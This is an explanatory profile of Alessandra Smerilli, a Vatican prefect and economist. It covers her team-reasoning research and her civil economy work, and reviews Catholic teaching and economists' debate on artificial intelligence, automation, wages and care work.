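# Alessandra Smerilli on artificial intelligence, work and economic justice

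## Her career and the economics behind her views

Alessandra Smerilli is an Italian economist and a Salesian sister, a member of the Catholic order formally called the Daughters of Mary Help of Christians. Since 1 September 2026 she has been prefect (head) of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department that deals with poverty, labour, migration, health and the environment. She took over a few months after Pope Leo XIV made artificial intelligence the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. She bases her arguments about work and technology on Catholic social teaching, the Church's teaching on economic and political life, and on civil economy, an Italian school of economics.

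She entered the order in 1997. According to National Catholic Reporter (2026), she holds doctorates in political economy from La Sapienza University in Rome and in economics from the University of East Anglia in Norwich, and she is a full professor of political economy at the Auxilium Faculty of Education in Rome. She began working for the Vatican in April 2020 as coordinator of the economy task force of its COVID-19 Commission. Pope Francis made her interim Secretary of the Dicastery in 2021, the first woman to hold that post in any dicastery, and full Secretary in April 2022. In the Dicastery's announcement, *Sister Alessandra Smerilli is the new Prefect of the Dicastery* (2026), Cardinal Michael Czerny, her predecessor as Prefect, compared the Secretary's job to a chief executive's. She also remains involved in research, and Robert Sugden, the economist who supervised her at East Anglia,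 told the student newspaper Concrete (2026) that they still often meet at workshops and conferences.

Pope Francis formed the Dicastery by merging four older councils, which had dealt with justice and peace, charitable relief, migrants and health workers. He signed the decree in 2016 and it took effect in 2017. The department supports bishops and local churches, advises the Pope and the rest of the Vatican administration, and spreads the Church's social teaching. It has influence through teaching, research and a very large network of local churches, but it cannot set wages or pass labour laws.

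### Four principles and what they imply for work

Historians usually date modern Catholic social teaching from *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on industrial workers that Leo XIII issued in 1891. Four of its ideas matter most for work and the sharing of economic gains.

In 1965 the Second Vatican Council defined the common good as, roughly, the set of social conditions that let all people and groups flourish. This differs from the sum of individual gains. Suppose a new machine raises a town's income by 10 million euros a year and leaves 200 people with no prospect of work. The machine passes a test that adds up gains and losses if the winners gain more than the losers lose. A common-good test also depends on whether those 200 people can still take part in the town's economic life, which the total gain does not show, however large it is.

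The universal destination of goods is the principle that the goods of the earth exist for everyone. It allows private property, but only conditionally. John Paul II wrote in 1987 that property carries a "social mortgage". He had already applied the principle to ownership in *Laborem Exercens*, his 1981 encyclical on work, where he took up proposals for joint ownership of the means of production, profit-sharing and workers' shareholding.

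In the same encyclical he argued that work of any kind has dignity and value chiefly because a person does it. Leo XIII had already applied this idea to wages in 1891, when he wrote that a wage too low to support a frugal worker is unjust even if the worker agreed to it.

Integral human development means the development of every person and of the whole person, a definition that dates to Paul VI in 1967. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development lists its physical, psychological, spiritual, cultural and social dimensions, and says that people do not thrive in isolation. Pay is therefore only one measure of a job. A well-paid job that ruins a worker's health or family life falls short of this standard, and so does an economy in which the only well-paid jobs do such harm.

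None of the four gives a specific figure, so two people can accept all of them and still disagree about the right minimum wage or how much of a firm its workers should own.

### Civil economy and relational goods

Civil economy addresses many of the same questions with an economist's tools. Exaudi's *Ideals in organizations* describes it as a humanistic proposal with the person as protagonist. The Italian economists Luigino Bruni and Stefano Zamagni are its best-known developers, and they trace it to Antonio Genovesi, a professor in eighteenth-century Naples. Smerilli thanks both men in her East Anglia thesis, *New Perspectives on Cooperation and Team Reasoning* (2014), and Bruni is her most frequent co-author. The International Union of Superiors General, which brings together the heads of women's religious orders, described her in *Sr. Alessandra Smerilli Appointed Prefect of the Dicastery*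 (2026) as one of the Church's leading voices in civil economy.

Civil economists put reciprocity inside the market. A buyer and a seller, or an employer and a worker, can each intend the other's benefit as well as their own, and on this view an economy works worse when they stop. In the textbook account, by contrast, each party pursues its own preferences, prices coordinate their choices, and gift, loyalty and friendship belong outside the market, in families or charities.

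The clearest case is relational goods, such as friendship or trust among colleagues, which exist only in a relationship and which nobody can enjoy alone. The philosopher Jane Heal doesn't use the economists' term, but she makes a similar observation in *On Discussing What We Should Do*, where she writes that many of the good things in life are essentially social. Two nurses who have shared a ward for years may trust each other, but neither can buy that trust, store it or take it to another hospital. Because the trust appears in nobody's accounts, a manager who separates them to save money on the rota destroys something of value without recording any loss.

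Friendship depends on motive. A nurse who is friendly only for what they can gain is offering something else, and their colleague would feel cheated to find out. A standard economist can add friendship to the list of things people want, which captures how much each nurse values the relationship but misses this dependence on motive.

### Team reasoning

Smerilli's own theoretical research deals with this gap between "I" and "we" in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In standard game theory, each player asks, "What should I do, given what I expect the others to do?" In team reasoning, a player asks, "What should we do?", works out the best combination of actions for the group, and then does her part. This research is not about AI and doesn't show what she thinks of it.

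The simplest illustration is a game in which two players each choose High or Low without being able to communicate. They get 10 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Almost everyone sees at once that they should choose High, but standard theory cannot easily explain why.

The first player's best reply is High if she expects her partner to choose High, and Low if she expects Low. More exactly, High has the higher expected payoff for her whenever she puts the chance of her partner choosing High above 1 in 11. Her partner is in the same position, and his choice depends on what he expects from her. Each can only conclude "High, if the other chooses High", and this chain of expectations has no end point. Both High-High and Low-Low are Nash equilibria, combinations in which neither player gains by changing alone, and best-reply reasoning does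 not determine which one the players will reach.

Kindness does not solve the puzzle either, because if each player cares about the sum of the two payoffs, the numbers become 20, 2 and 0 and the same problem remains. Team reasoning solves it because a player who asks what the pair should do compares the four combinations, sees that High-High is best, and plays High.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a harder case, each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −3. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats −3. Two players who reason individually therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Two team reasoners cooperate, because an average of 3 is the best the pair can do.

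That assumes that both of them reason as a team. Michael Bacharach, the Oxford economist who took the theory furthest, dropped the assumption. Let each player team-reason with probability *w*, and otherwise defect. If the group's plan is to cooperate, there are three possible results:

| Result | Probability | Average payoff per player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | *w*² | 3 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 2*w*(1 − *w*) | ½ |
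| Both defect | (1 − *w*)² | 1 |

The expected payoff from a plan of cooperation is 3*w*² − *w* + 1, while a plan of defection gives 1 for certain. Cooperation is therefore the better plan only when 3*w*² is larger than *w*, that is, when *w* exceeds 1/3. Below that, even a player wholly committed to the group should defect, because lone cooperators lower the group's average too often. Bacharach called this circumspect team reasoning.

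When *w* is above 1/3, the theory still requires a sacrifice. If *w* is one half, a player can expect 0 for herself from cooperating and 2.5 from defecting. So team reasoning cannot be an indirect form of self-interest.

### Her addition to Bacharach's theory

If the theory takes as given *w*, the likelihood that people think as "we", then its explanation of cooperation is nearly circular: people cooperate when they are in a cooperative frame of mind. Bacharach saw this problem and called it a lacuna in his work. He died in 2002 before filling it, and Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold edited his unfinished book for publication in 2006.

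Smerilli replied in the article *We-thinking and vacillation between frames* (2012), published in the journal *Theory and Decision*. She had worked out the model in a 2010 working paper of the same title. She starts from Bacharach's notion of a frame, the set of concepts a person uses in thinking about a decision. A frame comes to mind without being chosen, much as someone looking at Rubin's vase sometimes sees a vase and sometimes two faces. Bacharach suggested that a person moves from "I" to "we" when she notices that the group's members could do better together than they do separately. He also noticed that a player about to cooperate may suddenly think that her partner could be planning to double-cross her, and so return to "I".

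Smerilli points out that Bacharach's formal theory did not allow that second movement. In his account, a person who sees the "we" frame also adopts it, and then recognises only "we" reasons. But a player who fears a double-cross has to hold both views within one deliberation, because she imagines her partner expecting her to cooperate as a team member and then exploiting that cooperation as an individual. Smerilli therefore separates seeing a frame from adopting it, and lets players move between frames in both directions.

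She measures the pull towards team reasoning by how much the group could gain by moving together from the outcome that individual reasoning recommends. The pull towards individual reasoning is how much each player could gain by breaking away alone from the outcome that team reasoning recommends. An outcome where both gains are zero, such as High-High, is stable from either point of view, and she calls it an I-we equilibrium. A player who arrives at Low-Low by individual reasoning will notice that the pair could do much better, switch to "we" reasoning, and stay with it.

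The prisoner's dilemma has no such stable outcome. The group is tempted to cooperate when both players defect, and each player is tempted to defect when both cooperate, so players keep switching between thinking as "I" and thinking as "we". Smerilli treats this as a Markov process, a series of random moves in which each step depends only on the present state. In the simplest version, the chance of moving from "I" to "we" is proportional to the group's temptation, and the chance of moving back is proportional to the combined individual temptations. The long-run probability of thinking as "we" is then the group's temptation divided by the sum of the group's temptation and the combined individual temptations.

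With the payoffs used above, the group's temptation at mutual defection is 2, because switching to mutual cooperation would raise the average payoff from 1 to 3. Each player's temptation at mutual cooperation is 1, because defecting alone would raise that player's payoff from 3 to 4, and the two players' temptations add up to 2. The group's temptation equals the players' combined temptation, so the probability of "we" is one half. Smerilli notes that people cooperate about half the time in laboratory prisoner's dilemmas, which fits the idea that people never settle on one way of thinking.

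The fit should not be given too much weight. Her model does not fix how to combine the individual temptations. She adds them as an illustration, but averaging them would raise the answer here from one half to two thirds. The formula also leaves out the lone cooperator's −3 because, to keep the model simple, she ignores the risk that a partner fails to do his share. Yet someone facing a loss of 300 would surely hesitate longer than someone facing a loss of 3. She gives a reason, missing from Bacharach's theory, why some games keep people in the "we" frame and others do not, but the exact probabilities are much less secure.

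Economists also disagree about what makes people start reasoning as a team, as Smerilli explains in her review *Theories of Team Reasoning* (2014). Bacharach holds that people do so automatically once they identify with a group. Sugden holds that they also need a shared reason to believe that the others are reasoning the same way. For a manager, getting staff to see a problem as "ours" would be nearly enough on Bacharach's account, but on Sugden's the staff would also need grounds for trusting one another.

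Smerilli tested the theory with Sugden and the economist Marco Faillo in an experiment that forms the last part of her thesis. They had participants play coordination games and compared team reasoning with level-k theory, in which people think a limited number of steps ahead about what others will do. People do seem to think as "we" at times, but team reasoning failed to predict choices when it picked out a result that was worse for the players than another available one and no more equal.

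### Why organisations lose their best people first

Smerilli and Bruni have argued that economists undervalue people who cooperate unconditionally. In a joint article that became another chapter of the thesis, they model a population whose members meet in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Some always defect and some always cooperate. Others cooperate until a partner defects, and a cautious group defects until a partner proves cooperative. In this model, only the unconditional cooperators, whom much of the literature calls "suckers", can draw the cautious players in, because everyone else meets a first defection with more defection. A modest number of unconditional cooperators can start cooperation in a population that had none, but too many make it easy for defectors to do well.

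Bruni and Smerilli bring the same concern to their work on values-based organisations. *The Economics of Values-Based Organisations* (2014) defines these as organisations with a mission and identity founded on ideals, such as charities, social enterprises and environmental, educational or cultural bodies. They depend on intrinsically motivated members, who do the work because they care about it and would do much of it without extra reward.

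They explain how it can decline by borrowing from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or protest, which he called voice. When he later revisited the book, Hirschman explained that he had generally treated voice as taking time, effort and sometimes money, and exit as taking none of these unless loyalty holds a person back. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave. Psych Safety's summary of the book gives his example of the Nigerian railways, whose potentially most vocal customers switched to lorries early and left behind those least likely to complain.

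In *The value of vocation*, Bruni and Smerilli (2009) apply this to ideals. When a school or a charity drifts from its mission, the members who came for the mission mind most and speak up. If managers ignore them, they leave, while colleagues who came mainly for the salary have less reason to. The organisation then loses its most committed workers, who are also its best critics.

Bruni and Smerilli then add a critical-mass model, in which each person's commitment depends on how many others are committed. In an invented example, ten people work at a charity. The first gives extra effort whatever the rest do, the second does so if at least one colleague does, the third if at least two do, and so on up to the tenth, who needs all nine. With everyone in place, all ten make the effort. The effect of losing one person depends on who leaves. If the tenth leaves, the other nine carry on as before.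 If the first leaves, the tenth sees only eight committed colleagues and stops, then the ninth sees seven and stops, and so on until nobody makes the effort.

Real thresholds are never so neatly spaced, and a gap in the sequence would stop the decline. The argument is also a model rather than an empirical finding. There is plenty of research on critical mass in organisations, but few studies had followed a cumulative decline of this kind when Bruni and Smerilli were writing.

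Replacing the people who leave is also difficult. In *Il Prezzo di Socrate* (2006), a paper on hiring, Bruni and Smerilli describe generational change as a typical critical moment, because founders retire and key members have to find successors. Employers don't know applicants' motives as the applicants themselves do. In *Vocation matters*, they add that every such organisation needs some people who teach or care for the sick out of vocation, not only for the wage, so a recruiter who looks only at skills and salary demands may miss the quality the organisation most needs.

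## What she has said about work, technology and economic justice

Smerilli talks about the economy mostly to employers, students, church workers and fellow sisters. Few of her statements about AI are easy to find. The clearest come from an interview with the Argentine news site Infobae in October 2026, shortly before Leo XIV visited Argentina.

### Artificial intelligence and large companies

Perfil's *Sor Alejandra, la mujer más poderosa del Vaticano* (2026) quotes Smerilli on AI. She preferred not to comment on a particular economic situation and said people should concern themselves instead with AI, which is developing very fast and could have very negative social consequences as well as positive ones. She called it a "tornado" passing through the whole world. She did not ask anyone to stop the process, but said society needs to "accompany" it to safeguard human reality while technology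 develops so fast.

Perfil presents these remarks as a reflection on AI's risks and opportunities in the labour market. In the words it quotes, Smerilli does not mention jobs, wages or who should receive the gains, so by "very negative" consequences she could mean unemployment or something else.

She said that protests are always a sign of social distress and of an anger that finds no other outlet, and that in Europe the protesters are mainly young people who cannot get a hearing. She said institutions need to understand that distress and work for the common good. So do companies, especially the large ones now "producing the great changes", which should not work only for their own interests. By saying "only", she leaves room for profit, as civil economy does.

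The tornado is an awkward image for this argument, because nobody steers a tornado and the people in its path can only take shelter. Her appeal to large companies depends on people being able to choose how AI is developed and used. A company that trains an AI system, or buys one to do the work of a call centre, could have decided differently.

She had taken part in discussions of AI for at least three years by then. On 23 September 2023 she spoke at a seminar on AI and education that the Auxilium faculty organised for academics and people from technology and consulting firms. Chinello (2024), in *Educazione e intelligenza artificiale*, lists the questions they discussed, including who controls AI, whether it can count as a common good and where the boundary between AI and human relationships lies. Chinello names Smerilli as a speaker but does not record her answers.

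### Development as removing obstacles

Smerilli compares economic progress to untangling a ball of wool. Pulling on the thread tightens the knot, so one has to loosen it in the order in which it became tangled. Chaves (2026), in *Sor Alessandra Smerilli, la economista de León XIV para el área social*, quotes her conclusion that to develop "is not to add, it is to remove what impedes".

A free training course does little for an unemployed single mother if nobody can look after her children during the classes, or if the last bus home leaves before class ends. Money spent on the course is wasted until both problems are solved.

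The image is less helpful for deciding what counts as an obstacle. An employer may see dismissal rules as the obstacle, while a trade unionist may see insecure contracts. Some obstacles can also be removed only by adding something, such as a school or an income. Smerilli does set one limit when she says that development "unties the knots, not the bonds". That would count against a reform that raised incomes by breaking up families or communities.

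She wants politicians, institutions, companies, workers, the Church and marginalised people to do the untangling together, and says that development comes from weaving, not from setting people against each other. This is easier to apply to a training scheme, from which everyone may gain, than to the division of a fixed sum. If new software saves a company a million euros, every euro that goes to shareholders is one that workers and customers do not get. They may still reach an agreement, but her metaphor of untangling wool does not include a way to decide how much each group should get.

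On 25 June 2026, the School of Government at Luiss, a university in Rome, gave her an honorary master's degree. According to the Dicastery's *Honorary Master’s Degree awarded to Sr. Alessandra Smerilli* (2026), she defined governing in her lecture as directing a society "toward a desirable future". She said governments do this by finding room for kinds of human development that do not yet exist, creating the conditions for them and removing obstacles to growth and innovation.

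She added that marginalised people should be "protagonists in building the future" and not simply recipients of public policies, a point she credited to Pope Francis. The lecture was not about AI, but in a warehouse the principle would mean giving staff a say in how new scheduling software assigns their shifts. A more conventional policy might offer them retraining after their jobs had gone. She seems to value the knowledge of people close to poverty as well as their consent. In October 2026 she told women religious (members of Catholic orders) in Chicago, "The data arrived late. You were already there", which the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development used as a headline. She apparently meant that the sisters saw needs before the statistics recorded them.

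Klipphan (2026), in *Los movimientos populares organizarán un encuentro previo a la llegada del papa*, announced a late-October meeting in Buenos Aires of bishops, Smerilli, social leaders and representatives of the "popular economy", the street vendors, waste pickers and others who make a living outside formal employment. According to Canales (2026), in *Los movimientos populares de Argentina llaman a organizarse frente a la deshumanización*, the movements' demands include decent work, care and democratic control of technology. The last demand, for a share of large companies' power, goes further than Smerilli's interview, in which she asked those companies to use their power for the common good.

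### Employers, workers and "economic conversion"

Smerilli has spoken about insecure work since at least 2021. On 24 June that year, she discussed it with Andrea Orlando, then Italy's labour minister, at the Italian embassy to the Holy See in Rome. Her order, the Daughters of Mary Help of Christians (2021), describes the meeting's theme as the "scourge of precarious and deteriorated work" after Covid, but does not report what either speaker proposed.

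Her most direct appeal to employers came in May 2026, when she was still Secretary of the Dicastery, at a meeting of Christian entrepreneurs and executives in Madrid. The meeting, held from 7 to 9 May, marked the 75th anniversary of Acción Social Empresarial, a Spanish Christian business association. In the Dicastery's *Sr. Smerilli’s Mission to Spain*, she describes the economy as a "living ecosystem of human relationships" and says that one of the greatest strengths of the association's members is their awareness of "the power of acting together". She told the audience to move from managing human resources to caring for people, who are described in the Dicastery's paraphrase as "the most precious capital".

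Suppose software takes over half of a payroll clerk's tasks. A manager of human resources compares the clerk's salary with the value of the remaining tasks and may merge two posts into one, while a manager who cares for the clerk asks what this person could do next and treats the cost of moving them into that work as part of running the firm.

The word "capital" weakens the appeal because firms replace capital when something cheaper does the same job. A firm that keeps workers because they are productive loses that reason once a machine is more productive. Smerilli gave the employers a better reason when she asked them to help women and men "fully flourish", because that aim does not depend on what a machine costs.

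In Bilbao on 11 May, Smerilli spoke to the diocese's pastoral workers about *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment. She said its basic observation is that environmental damage and human exclusion both come from a model of development that puts profit first, "reduces life to mere technology" and ignores human dignity.

An economist could restate part of this as a problem of costs that companies leave others to pay. A factory that pollutes a river leaves the clean-up to people downstream, and one that dismisses 200 workers leaves much of the cost to their families, the town and the state. Neither cost reduces the factory's profit. But profit cannot be the whole explanation, since Soviet planners had no shareholders when they diverted the rivers that fed the Aral Sea to grow cotton. Her phrase about reducing life to technology fits that case better, because the planners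 treated a whole region as an engineering problem.

That afternoon she met students from the University of Deusto and a group of Catholic entrepreneurs, and called for "a true economic conversion". She meant a change in structures and systems, but "first and foremost" in consciences. She said the future depends on the daily decisions of businesses, financiers and institutions, and on how people think about work, profit and social responsibility.

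### Inequality and migration

She had made a related argument about inequality the previous August in Cape Town, at the G20 Interfaith Forum, a gathering of religious groups linked to the G20. In her *Session on Sustainability*, she calls migration a symptom of deeper imbalances, with roots in inequality, conflict and environmental damage. Climate change is a "threat multiplier" because it worsens the position of communities already struggling with poverty. A poor farmer may lose the farm in a drought that would destroy only one harvest for a rich farmer, and the poor farmer's family then has to leave.

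She also cited predictions of about 200 million refugees in the coming decades. This figure should be treated with caution because the World Bank's similar 2021 projection, of up to 216 million climate migrants by 2050, counts people who move within their own countries, while a refugee is legally someone who has crossed a border.

In Cape Town she mainly proposed a change of outlook, in which societies learn to see migrants as members of one human family and to welcome and integrate them. She gave the practical example of Borgo Laudato Si', a 55-hectare Church project in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome. She said it gives refugees shelter and material help alongside education and research on sustainable living. In Cape Town she also praised *Laudato Si'* for challenging dominant ideas of economic growth, whereas at Luiss she wanted governments to clear obstacles to growth.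 The two positions are compatible if she judges growth by what it does for people, as the idea of integral human development requires.

### Care work and the policies she asks for

She came closest to a policy programme in Milan in March 2025, at Pact4Future, a forum that Bocconi University and the newspaper *Corriere della Sera* organise. The Dicastery's *Sr. Alessandra Smerilli at ‘Pact4Future’* (2025) summarises her argument from a session on global health and inequality. She argued that work and care are both forms of participation through which people feel recognised. In her view, work has seen great social and economic progress over the years, but care has not and is often less well paid than before. She therefore wants social policy to give care work its proper value, but thinks this will fail unless society restructures work and the time people give to it.

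Pay and time are connected because jobs with long or unpredictable hours suit people who have someone else at home to look after the children or an elderly parent. That person, usually a woman, works shorter hours for lower pay and eventually gets a smaller pension. Higher wages for nurses and home helps would be welcome but would not change how that household divides paid work and care. Shorter or more flexible hours for everyone would let both partners do paid work and share the care.

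She gives no country, period or figure for the claim that care pay has fallen, and it may be true of some care jobs and false of others. Her objection to treating care as something "to be contracted out" also carries a risk, because if families took back the work that nurseries and care homes now do, much of it would probably fall to women again. The objection makes more sense alongside her call to change working time so that more people can do some of the caring themselves.

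In Milan, Smerilli called for better recognition of care work and a different organisation of working time, but she did not propose specific measures such as a monthly allowance for carers, a 32-hour week or a minimum hourly rate for home helps. Her principle that marginalised people should help to shape policy concerns how governments decide, and is compatible with many different decisions. She made moral appeals to employers in Madrid, to people's consciences in Bilbao and to large companies in Buenos Aires. She did not discuss basic income, tax, debt relief or financial regulation in these talks, so the talks do not show her views on those subjects.

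### When competition rewards replacing workers

An appeal to employers' consciences is hard to follow if their competitors ignore it. In a hypothetical example, ten firms process insurance claims. Each employs 100 people at €40,000 a year and makes a small profit. New software costing €300,000 a year can do the work of 30 employees. Nine firms buy it, dismiss 30 people each and cut their prices by 10 per cent. The tenth keeps all its staff and doesn't buy the software, but it has to match the new price or lose its customers.

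| € million a year | Every firm before | Firm that replaces 30 workers | Firm that keeps all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Wages | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Software | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other costs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Profit | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.3 |

The tenth firm now loses €300,000 a year. If it closes, 100 people lose their jobs, whereas its less scrupulous competitors dismissed 30 each. The owner could instead buy the software and move the 30 workers to other tasks, but they would have to bring in an extra €600,000 a year, or €20,000 each, for the firm to break even. That may be possible if customers will pay for quicker or more personal service, but not if they care only about price.

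Employers have more freedom where competition is weaker. A company with few rivals and high margins can afford to keep more people than it needs, as many of the large technology companies can. Even a firm under pressure can choose how it treats the people who leave. In the example, retraining all 30 at €10,000 each would be a one-time cost of €300,000, half of one year's profit after the change. The employer's conscience could make a real difference to those workers, although it would not save their jobs.

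To save jobs in a competitive market, firms usually need a rule that binds their rivals as well. A law or a sector-wide agreement could require every firm to offer a year of redeployment before dismissing anyone. They would then all carry the same cost, and none would lose customers to the others by complying, though prices would be higher and some clients might turn to suppliers abroad. Similarly, in Smerilli's academic work on team reasoning, cooperating is best for the group only when enough others are likely to cooperate.

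As far as the Dicastery's account shows, Smerilli did not address this objection in Spain, but her remarks there suggest a possible reply. The economic conversion she describes includes structures, and good rules depend on people supporting them. An employer who cares about the staff may support a redeployment law that a competitor interested only in profit would lobby against. A change of heart could then protect workers through legislation even where it could not protect them within a single firm. To make this reply herself, Smerilli would have to say which rules she wants employers to support.

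## The Vatican's official teaching on AI and work, and her part in it

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026) is dated 15 May, 135 years to the day after *Rerum Novarum*. Its fourth chapter includes a long passage on work, between those on truth and freedom, that discusses the value of work before unemployment. That order fits John Paul II's view that work matters chiefly because a person does it. On that view, someone who loses a job loses more than a wage.

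According to a summary in the Sisters of Mercy's *Pope Leo's 'Magnifica humanitas'*, Leo says technology is neither "a force antagonistic to humanity" (paragraph 4) nor "inherently evil" (paragraph 9). But he denies that it is neutral, because he thinks it takes on the character of the people who "devise, finance, regulate, and use it".

Those four verbs divide responsibility among several parties. When a hospital buys software to schedule its nurses' shifts, for example, the developer has already decided whether the program should only minimise wage costs or also let nurses swap shifts, and the investors have decided how soon it had to make money. The state decides how much notice of a shift employers must give, and the hospital decides whether a ward sister can overrule the program. None of the verbs in Leo's sentence refers specifically to unions, but a union can bargain with the hospital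 and lobby the state.

Leo complains that AI often forces people to keep up with machines, when designers could have built "machines to work with those who work". He closely follows *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican dicasteries published in January 2025. In paragraph 67, *Antiqua et Nova* also warns that AI can deskill workers, put them under automated surveillance and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks. For example, a call-centre worker whose software allows six minutes a call may keep the same job and salary but have little room for the judgement that made the job worth doing.

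Leo also calls for the "disarmament of AI". He means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition, which he finds in the economy as well as in war. Fear of rivals leads a company to install an AI system before it knows what will happen to its staff, so disarming AI in the economy requires a rule that binds competitors too, as in the earlier claims-processing example.

He contrasts two biblical building projects, the Tower of Babel and the reconstruction of Jerusalem. El Pregonero's *La IA debe ser un instrumento para lograr el bien común* (2026) reports that Cardinal Czerny, in a speech to a European AI forum on 19 November, pointed out that both were collective efforts. They differed in how people built them and what came of it. Applied to the economy, this means that a large total output does not show that a society has used AI well, which the idea of the common good also implies.

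### Zamagni's reading: work as a need

Stefano Zamagni, one of the two civil economists Smerilli thanks in her thesis, comments on this part of the encyclical in *Il lavoro umano nella “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026) and directs readers to paragraphs 148 to 163. He says that for some decades after the war, a mechanism passed a good part of each rise in productivity from capital to workers and the wider economy, and that Leo invites people to find out where and why it broke down. He writes, without giving figures, that firms adopting AI now record higher productivity and profits while real wages lag and labour's share of national income keeps falling.

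His main proposal is that the law should recognise work as a fundamental human need, prior to any right. He thinks need is a firmer basis than right because governments can suspend rights but not a fundamental need. Work has an "acquisitive" dimension, the income it brings, and an "expressive" one, the chance to develop one's talents. He wants work always to be both just, meaning fairly paid, and decent, meaning that it lets the worker flourish. The production process should therefore adapt to people.

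That last step is weaker than it looks, because a government that cannot abolish hunger by decree can still leave people hungry. Calling work a need explains why it matters, but a dismissed worker would also want a right to it, because a right gives them a claim to take to court.

The two dimensions are more useful as a test of policy. On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. According to Zamagni, the company proposed a robot tax, a public wealth fund, a 32-hour week with no cut in pay, and income support that starts automatically once unemployment caused by AI passes a threshold.

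The wealth fund and the income support would serve the acquisitive dimension by replacing lost pay, but neither would give a former payroll clerk anything to do. The shorter week does more for the expressive dimension because it could spread the remaining work among more people, but paying a 40-hour wage for 32 hours raises the hourly cost of labour by 25 per cent. The labour cost of each unit stays the same if AI also raises output per hour by 25 per cent, but rises by nearly 14 per cent if AI raises output per hour by only 10 per cent.

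The effect of a robot tax depends on its size. In the claims-processing example, each firm saved a net €900,000 a year by replacing 30 workers with software. A tax of €400,000 would give the state money it could spend on retraining, but the firm would still save money by dismissing the workers. Only a tax above €900,000 would make it cheaper to keep them.

Zamagni's own objections are political. During the New Deal, he writes, politicians, social movements and intellectuals proposed the reforms that regulated companies, whereas OpenAI is proposing the remedies for its own effects. He adds that OpenAI takes disruption for granted and does not ask whether a fast move towards superintelligence is right. The first objection does not show that a wealth fund would fail, since a dismissed clerk would benefit from it whoever suggested it. The second is stronger, because a company that offers to share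 the gains may leave the speed and direction of development out of the negotiation.

Zamagni is less reliable on what AI is. He calls it "a new form of life" and presents this as Leo's correction of people who see it as only a technology. But he also reports that Leo distinguishes intelligence, which a machine can simulate, from wisdom, which comes only from living a life, and that distinction makes little sense if the machine is alive.

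### Does Leo challenge automation itself?

Zamagni credits Leo with exposing the assumption that nobody can change AI's course. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024, thinks Leo did not go that far. In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, Acemoglu (2026) welcomes the encyclical and agrees that technology is never neutral. But he writes, in Social Europe's version of the text, that Leo "stops short of questioning the prevailing AI design philosophy". By that philosophy he means the industry's aim of imitating human abilities and automating human tasks until one system can do everything a person can.

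He argues that people and machines learn differently. People form hypotheses from a few examples and correct them through contact with others, while AI models need enormous training sets and are good at finding patterns in them. It would therefore be more productive to build AI that does what people cannot, such as diagnostic tools for electricians or tools that help nurses interpret symptoms. He also doubts that governments can automate first and redistribute later. He says four decades of digital automation concentrated the gains at the top and reduced the number of middle-skill jobs, while productivity growth was disappointing. He expects the damage to be worst in poorer countries, where a decent job is often the only reliable way out of poverty.

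Leo partly answers this in the sentence Acemoglu quotes, because asking for machines that "work with those who work" sets a standard for design. *Antiqua et Nova* goes a little further. It explicitly contrasts AI that replaces workers with AI that complements them, and warns that replacement could benefit a few and impoverish many.

But when a machine takes over the payroll clerk's whole job, nobody has to keep up with it. Leo's sentence protects only workers who still have jobs, so it doesn't address Acemoglu's question about those who lose them. To object to full automation, Leo has to rely on the value of work itself. If people need work in order to develop, as Zamagni holds, a society that automated everything would harm them even if it paid everyone generously.

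This may be a stronger basis than Acemoglu's, because part of his case depends on machines being poor imitators. In May he wrote that AI models had yet to show genuine creativity. In August he told Fortune (2026) that frontier models were making real advances in comprehension, coding and scientific and mathematical discovery, and he praised "the way proofs are being done". As machines get better at human tasks, this weakens his argument that imitation is inefficient, but not his argument about who receives the gains.

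Acemoglu proposes more specific policies than Leo does. He wants antitrust action against the dominant platforms, public investment in AI that complements people, regulation of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and rights for workers and citizens over the data that AI systems use. Of these, the investment would most directly affect how AI is designed. Leo's standard alone gives a firm no reason to choose a tool that complements workers when one that replaces them is cheaper.

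### Evidence on jobs

Economists have found the clearest signs of trouble among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment among more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew.

The three economists used records from ADP, a very large American payroll company. They compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firms, so that a bad year for a whole firm would not look like an effect of AI. They found the declines mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. This supports the distinction Acemoglu wants Leo to press.

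A relative decline of 13 per cent can occur even when far fewer than 13 per cent of the jobs disappear. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each start with 100 young workers. If the less exposed group grows to 110 and the exposed group falls to about 96, the exposed group is 13 per cent behind but has lost only about 4 workers. The rest of the gap comes from the other group's growth.

Employers may also cut jobs before AI can do the work. Zamagni cites a survey of more than 1,000 executives, conducted in December 2025 and published by Harvard Business Review in January 2026. The executives said that their companies were cutting staff, but almost always because of what they expected AI to do later. Executives may find AI a more flattering explanation for cuts than weak sales. Even so, a firm that dismisses people because of a forecast is choosing to do so before AI has forced it to,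 so an appeal to its conscience has a better chance of changing its decision.

Leo's complaint about pace also has some support. Zamagni reports research at Berkeley in which greater efficiency filled workers' time with new tasks instead of freeing it, sometimes to the point of burnout. Workers often took on the extra tasks willingly, and used their breaks to send the software one more instruction. A rule against employers imposing a machine's pace would not cover work that people take on willingly.

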